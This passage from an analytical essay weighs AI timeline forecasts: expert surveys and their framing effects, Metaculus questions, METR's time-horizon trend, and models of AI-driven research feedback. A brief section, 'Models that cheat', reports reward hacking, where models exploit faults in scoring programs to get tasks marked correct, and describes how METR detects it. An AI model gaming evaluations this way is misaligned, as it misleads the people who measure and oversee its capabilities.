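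Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap between the two dates. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Just before answering the occupations question, people had also estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Those earlier questions may have reminded them of hard cases that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. If so, the later date is the more carefully considered estimate.

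Another part of the survey supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year wait for all tasks than to the 93-year wait for all occupations. But reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, so the wait for all tasks should be longer than 19 years.

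Adamczewski found that people had reported the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date. He recommends combining the two, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. That is a reasonable compromise for someone who can't tell which answer to believe, but the answers contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

### Asking for a year or a probability

People's answers also depended on whether they were asked for years or probabilities. Among those who gave years, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median respondent put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so a difference in their opinions is unlikely to be the cause. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

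After curve fitting, the estimated time until a 50% chance was 17 years in one version of the question and 34 in the other. The 2047 date therefore depends partly on the decision to give each version to half the sample.

| Question in the 2023 survey | 50% date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents give years | 2040 |
| All tasks, both versions together | 2047 |
| All tasks, respondents give probabilities | 2057 |
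| Tasks and occupations combined (Adamczewski) | 2073 |
| All occupations, both versions together | 2116 |

Respondents may take the years in the question as a hint about which timelines are reasonable. A question about the next 10, 20 and 40 years could make 40 years sound like an ordinary wait.

A larger sample can't fix the distortion caused by question wording. With thousands of respondents, individual mistakes tend to cancel out, and researchers can calculate the average opinion very precisely. But wording that pushes everyone in the same direction still distorts that average. Grace and colleagues accept that such large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of their results.

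Dates can also differ for better reasons, such as referring to different levels of capability. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of AI that could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of AI that could do 99% of them within 50 years. It makes sense to expect the last few tasks to take longest.

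### Who answers, and why

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the latest AI Impacts survey. The 50% date has moved to 2042 for all tasks and to 2098 for all occupations, which still leaves a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026.

AI Impacts has kept its main survey question much the same, so changes between surveys are easier to interpret than any one date. The predicted wait until AI can do all tasks fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. If the question's wording adds or removes a decade, it probably does so in every survey, and the fall is too large to dismiss.

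People who reply to a survey may still differ from those who don't. AI Impacts sent its latest invitation to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Staff at the leading AI companies, who know most about unreleased systems, are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people with unusual views had been keener to take part in their survey and found no large effect. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The low share also raises doubts about the respondents' expertise, because most were answering a question outside their daily work, perhaps for the first time.

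Smaller surveys are easier for one group to dominate. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports the 2012–13 survey behind the figures in Bostrom's book. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with more certainty, than people at two general AI conferences.

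Forecasters' incentives matter too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims about AI partly for marketing. That is a good reason to check company leaders' claims, but not to assume they are wrong, since Todd found that the leaders had recently been only a little too optimistic. Academics who answer a survey have little commercial reason to exaggerate, but they also face no penalty for spending thirty seconds on a question and getting it wrong.

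### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, LEAP, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AGI under a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human.

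The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but they now give a slightly earlier date.

Headlines that give the expert date as 2050 leave out the condition attached to it, which experts gave a probability of 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if the condition holds gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the same calculation gives 60% by 2065. The unconditional 50% date is therefore around 2057. This is approximate, because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

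The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what AI can do. Forecasters must account for colleagues who will call something AGI too early and others who will never accept that anything is AGI. The institute uses such questions because it can't directly measure whether AI beats professionals in every occupation, but an earlier question of this kind caused problems.

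The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for reality. Its first report on the panel presented the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone chooses that scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Both will answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress is impossible.

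The readers were right, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The report had given a scenario a 23% chance, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree. The first panelist could answer that question with 0% and the second with 23%.

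Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI. Panelists who expected less capable AI still had to choose one of the three scenarios, so the votes would be hard to interpret even with the correct label.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts came to agree with each other, a great deal of uncertainty about the future would therefore remain.

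### What Metaculus asks

Forecasters on the platform Metaculus give much earlier dates. In late October 2026, their median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI (about 1,900).

Metaculus's questions resolve when one system passes a short list of tests, not when AI can do everyone's job. For weakly general AI, the tests include a school maths exam, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a text-based Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. General AI has to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, explains that participants in this test can send text, images and audio, and that the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble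 a complicated model car.

A system could pass all these tests and still be bad at accounting. An AI company could also automate most office work without building the car or organising the Turing test, and the question would then stay open. The Metaculus dates are earlier than the AI Impacts ones mostly because the milestones are easier, but the forecasts are also more recent and come from people who chose to forecast AI.

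The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that anyone can join Metaculus and that its scoring system rewards people for accurate forecasts and for updating them. This is a better incentive than a survey offers, but it is weak for distant dates. Anthony (2020) posed the weak-AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which is due to close in 2200, so someone who forecasts 2090 may die before the forecast is scored.

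Some of the forecasts also seem to be out of date. In October 2026, the middle half of the community's distribution for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026, already in the past. People may not have updated their forecasts, or they may think that an existing system would pass if tested. The Metaculus median has been unstable too. It was October 2027 in October 2025 and June 2028 in June 2026, before it moved back to September 2027.

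### Questions about superintelligence

Very few of these questions are about superintelligence, and most of those are about how long it will take to arrive after some easier milestone. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI "vastly better than humans" at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. The 50% point must fall between those two delays. Adding them to the median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence gives a date for superintelligence between 2049 and 2077, before allowing for the wording effects.

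The median answer to a similar Metaculus question is 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Only 357 people have answered it, and the middle half of their distribution runs from about 8 months to almost 10 years. Adding 28.1 months to the September 2027 date gives January 2030, ten months before the community's date for the first general AI. Adding medians is a rough method, and the long tails of both distributions probably make the true combined date later. The forecasters also differ from question to question. Even so, the three Metaculus dates should not be presented as a single view of the future.

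Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 21% of respondents expected it in six to ten years, 13% thought it might take more than 25, and 6% said it already existed. The last group was only about six people, but they were judging the same AI systems as everyone else. On AGI, 22% said it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Most of these AGI estimates are much earlier than LEAP's median of 2050, but Cybernews asked only about AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks.

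All these answers predate METR's November 2026 findings about the pace of work at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how many people reconsidered their timelines after those findings. A new round of surveys might well give earlier dates.

Premise 3 is true of surveys and platforms, and many of their dates come from hastier judgement than the word "expert" suggests. The answers are still useful evidence of what AI researchers believe. In 2023, the field's average forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2027, which counts against the claim that the field dismisses early dates. But rephrasing the question can move a forecast from 2040 to 2057, so a government can't use it to decide which of those years to prepare for.

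## Timelines that rest on trends in measured capability

Some forecasters extend a trend instead of polling people. They plot a measure of what AI can do against time and continue the line until it reaches a level they think matters. If the trend alone determined the date, premise 3 would be false for these timelines, because they would rest on measurement and not on expert judgement.

The most popular measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed it because it is hard to tell from a test score what AI can do in practice. Tests also become too easy within a few years, and their successors use different scales. Measuring tasks by human working time puts easy and hard ones on the same scale.

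### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and the tasks take them from one second to more than a working day. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

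AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a computer marks the results. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

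In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) rearranges the curve to give the time horizon for any success rate p:

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the time horizon is h. At 80% it equals 1/4, so the time horizon is shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not, as is often assumed, to how long AI can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest.

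Finally, METR plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. If H₀ is the current time horizon and d is the doubling time, the line predicts that after a time t it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

### Three doubling times from one chart

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
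|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range of the test |
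| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not known |

The first four rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR also reported a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Growth sped up, so a trend fitted from 2019 includes a slower period, while one fitted from 2024 rests on far fewer models.

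The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new task set raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November, and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the two faster rates that METR gave in January.

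### How long until AI can do a year's work?

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. These would take 1.7 years at 89 days per doubling, 2.5 years at 131 days and 3.7 years at 196 days.

The 16-hour figure in these calculations is not exact, so the table varies the starting value across the interval that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives for Opus 4.6.

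| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Years at 89 days | Years at 131 days | Years at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The top of the interval is thirteen times the bottom, but at the fastest rate this difference moves the date by only eleven months. The choice of rate moves the date more, by about two years in most rows.

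A stricter success rate pushes the date back further. When Mythos Preview's result alarmed many people in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that AI's main weakness is unreliability. The model's 80% time horizon was only about four hours. Starting from four hours adds two doublings, which take about six months at the fastest rate and thirteen at the slowest. This delay stays the same if the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at the same rate, and METR finds that they have grown at very similar rates so far.

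Neither a 50% nor an 80% success rate is good enough for work where mistakes have serious consequences. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few faulty ones. Calculating one from METR's formula gives unstable results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an early estimate for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Under the formula, those two values imply a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds, while Mythos Preview's 16 hours and 4 hours imply about ten minutes. Such a large increase in a few months probably has more to do with the curve fitting than with reliability.

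On the November figures, Astra needs 5.6 doublings to get from 40 hours to 2,000, which would take twenty months, until spring 2028. The same calculation in early 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and METR's original doubling time of seven months, would have given mid-2031. METR had also mentioned a possible faster doubling time of four months, which would have given late 2028. Both of these dates came from the same chart, so the forecast depended on which rate the forecaster believed.

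### When extending a line works

Extrapolation has a respectable record, since simple rules and statistical models both forecast better than the average expert Tetlock studied. For technology, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) presents the best-developed case and works out how large the errors in such forecasts should be.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Both μ and K differ between technologies. A forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and extends it τ years into the future.

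Her forecast can go wrong through bad luck or a bad estimate. The shocks over the next τ years add up to a variance of K²τ. The past shocks also distorted her estimate of the drift, which has a variance of K²/m, and she repeats that mistake every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For short forecasts the first term dominates, and the typical error grows with the square root of the forecast range. When the forecast range exceeds the number of years of data, the second term becomes larger and the error grows almost in proportion to the range. Farmer and Lafond's full formula also allows for uncertainty about K. A single technology's history is too short to test the formula, so they divided each technology's errors by its own volatility and pooled many technologies in one test. Errors in forecasts from past data grew roughly as the theory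 implied.

Suppose AI's time horizon doubles three times a year on average, with a typical yearly shock of one doubling. Seven doublings should then take 2.3 years. With six years of data, the formula gives a typical error of 1.8 doublings, or about seven months. With two years of data, the error is about nine months. If noise were the only source of error, the forecast would therefore be fairly precise, so the randomness of progress is not a sufficient reason to doubt it.

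The formula's assumptions are harder to defend for AI. Dollars measure the price of any solar panel in much the same way, but an AI's time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. The drift also has to stay constant, and it appears to have risen around 2024. If that change was permanent, the older data are misleading and the forecaster should discard most of them, but discarding them is a mistake if the rise was just a lucky run. Finally, whatever drove past progress must continue, without running short or being accelerated by the progress itself, as it might be if AI does more of the research.

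The shape of the curve is a further assumption. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR points out that small changes in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. The chart therefore can't rule out a ceiling a little above today's models.

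### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original task set contained only 14 tasks of that length. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

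Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks, so METR could not say how much longer its time horizon might be. David Rein of METR said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded in April that nobody knew whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

The longer-term trend is much more secure than the individual values. From GPT-4 to Astra, the time horizon rose almost 700-fold. That is 9.4 doublings in 42 months, or one every 4.5 months. Even if METR's estimate for GPT-4 was half the true value and its estimate for Astra was double the true value, there would still have been 7.4 doublings, or one every 5.7 months. The longer tasks in the November update also make it less likely that the faster growth was an accident, though people have not completed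 and timed every task in the update.

Analysis choices affect a forecast less than the tasks do. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A cut of that size moves a forecast by about a month at the fastest rate of growth.

### Models that cheat

Models sometimes get a task marked as correct without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts. Several people then check these attempts and change the scores if necessary. METR also removed some tasks from Time Horizon 1.1 because they were too easy to cheat on.

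Undetected cheating would not matter much if it inflated every model's time horizon by the same factor. If every measured horizon were twice the true one, the forecast date would be one doubling time later, or about three months at the fastest rate. But newer models may also be better at cheating, and then part of the measured growth would be false. If the inflation factor doubled every year, an apparent doubling time of 89 days would really be about 118 days.

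Training can also make measured progress misleading, even when models really complete METR's tasks. AI companies can train their models on any task that a computer can mark, and this may not make the models better at work that nobody can mark automatically.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes the chart almost useless as evidence about whether AI can replace workers. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real jobs: they involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish a mistake. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff.

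METR accepts much of this. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic test did. In a 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence does not support.

The best attempt to measure the gap is Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which uses records from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the time horizons implied by benchmarks with AI's performance on real work. At an 80% success rate, the AI managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmarks implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

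Those ratios put the benchmark figures at roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam derived both from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. METR did not measure either figure directly. Naam also raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. That adjustment makes AI look more capable, and Naam finds that his conclusions hold under other choices.

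Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a job that METR counts as ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher one. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold. Naam is right that the whole gap is bigger than tenfold, but messiness can't explain all of it.

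A fixed gap between benchmark and real-work time horizons would only delay the date. As Naam says, even a hundredfold difference is just seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, shifting METR's line a few years to the right won't give a date for real work, because the real-work line is less steep.

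Four months is a short period for such a claim, since even at METR's latest rate it should contain barely more than one doubling. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may give it harder ones as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But the records cover the work that matters most to the shortest timelines, so they deserve more weight than another test of well-defined tasks.

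METR's newer experiments also support Naam's view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeated failures show no rate of improvement to extrapolate, so the models might start succeeding next year or in ten years.

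In another experiment, METR compared the cost of human and AI research. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models tried to improve on a recent record with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that each 1% improvement by humans cost around $2,500, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It also estimated that AI was cheaper only for budgets below a threshold that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The models are still weak at open-ended research, but some can now make small improvements.

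### Compute, power and money

Trends in capability depend on trends in company spending. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon required twice as much spending. Seven doublings would then multiply the bill by 128, turning a $10 billion project into a $1.3 trillion one. The real increase is probably smaller, since better algorithms account for some of the gains. But chips, power stations and investors' patience are all finite, and METR's trend line would not show in advance that one of them was about to run out.

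The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in measured capability would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason is that companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 2% to 50% of its computing increases that part 25-fold even if the total stays the same, but it can't repeat that increase. METR's November figures show little sign of a slowdown, though 2027 has not started.

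METR's staff looked for such limits during their 2026 investigation at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but they said they had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed their minds about the obstacles several times. They were sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If the economists are right, the recent rate will last only as long as budgets keep growing.

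Earlier timelines extrapolated computing power directly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She used several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation a human brain performs by adulthood to the total performed over the course of evolution. She then forecast when a company could afford that much computation, given falling prices, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median forecast was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

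Her model made its assumptions explicit, but the biological comparisons differed by many orders of magnitude, and she had to weight them by her own judgement. Cotra now works at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she guessed that AI would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on METR's sort of software tasks by the end of that year. Another doubling from Astra's time horizon of a work week would give about 80 hours, so her guess looks reasonable, if slightly high.

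### How much judgement remains

Extrapolation still requires judgement, but it makes individual judgements easier to see and their effects easier to measure. The table shows how much each one delays the date.

| Choice | Extra doublings | Delay at 89 days | Delay at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require three years of human work, not one | 1.6 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Require 80% success, not 50% | 2 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
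| Use real work at OpenAI, with Naam's 33-fold gap | 5 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Require a field where AI's time horizon is a thousandth as long | 10 | 2.4 years | 5.3 years |

Kokotajlo's decision to require one year of human work instead of three would therefore bring his date forward by only five to ten months on its own.

The last row matters more for superintelligence, which has to be good at nearly everything. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined tasks outside software, such as driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The date of superintelligence would therefore depend on the slowest field, unless AI systems that had already mastered software could do research that sped up progress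 in the others.

Forecasters who use the same METR data can get different dates once they add assumptions about what follows. In February 2026 METR published Thomas Kwa's forecast that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. His model had only eight adjustable numbers and was based on a more complicated one from the AI Futures Project. By November that project's members thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. The milestones differ somewhat, and Kwa made his forecast before nine months of fast progress, but a five-year difference is large for forecasters with such similar methods.

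So premise 3 is only half true of these timelines. Readers can learn that time horizons have doubled every few months without trusting METR's staff as forecasters, and critics can check the tasks or refit the curve. But no point on the trend line marks superintelligence. METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes a person, so a task that no person can complete has no length. The scale can show AI catching up with skilled humans on certain kinds of work. To date the arrival of an AI that far exceeds the best of them, forecasters have to add a theory about what happens after AI catches up.

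## The step from automated AI research to superintelligence

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon after AI catches up with human researchers rely on a theory of feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. No company has ever handed its research over to AI completely, so his prediction can't be tested against a past case.

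### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think Good was too sure of himself. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable AI with half the computation. Suppose the number of human researchers and computer chips stays fixed. Past discoveries then affect how hard it is to make new ones, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. In the simplest version, a single exponent, E, combines both effects:

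dA/dt = c × A^E

E is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when A rises by 1%. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if E is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.4 to E. If AI's help with research contributes another 0.9, E is 1.3 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. If AI contributes only 0.3, E is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months in every case.

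| E | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 4 weeks | 28 months |

With E at 1.3, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite after 32 months. That can't happen, so E must fall at some point. Some algorithms are already close to a ceiling. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

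In industries from farming to semiconductors, where past discoveries are the only feedback, economists have found exponents well below 1. Steady progress there has required more and more researchers. AI could supply them, but how much they would add to E is an empirical question that Good does not address in his argument.

### Waiting for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training AI models, which takes chips as well as clever people. Imagine a researcher who spends half her time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first half u times faster, her projects go faster by a factor of

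1 / (0.5 + 0.5/u)

Doubling the speed of her own work makes the projects 1.33 times as fast. Speeding it up twelvefold makes them 1.85 times as fast, and even an infinite speedup could only make them twice as fast. AI's contribution to E therefore shrinks as the AI improves, and a loop that began above the threshold can drop below it.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. They also report that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

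AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. But some improvements only help in very large training runs, so small experiments can't test them. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern continues, a company with brilliant automated researchers and no new chips would eventually run out of improvements it could use. It could buy more chips with the money its AI earns, but building factories and power stations takes longer than writing code.

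### What goes into the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built a computer model of this feedback loop to forecast dates. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the project dates by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Coding is only part of research, so the next milestone, SAR, also requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The last stage, from SAR to TED-AI, covers every other field.

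| Stage | What researchers can measure | What forecasters must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Today to Automated Coder | Time horizons, growth in computing power | How long a time horizon is long enough |
| Automated Coder to SAR | Benchmark scores, staff reports of how much AI helps | How good AI's research taste is, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of experiments slows research |
| SAR to TED-AI | Almost nothing yet | How much more progress is needed, and whether AI research can supply it |

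The judgements are concentrated in the later rows. An error about the last row also affects the estimated date of superintelligence more than an error about the first, because the first stage may be nearly over.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had little idea how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of spending on AI agents, and about fifteen interviews with staff.

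Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it considers very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

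METR got a higher figure than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

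METR gives two reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

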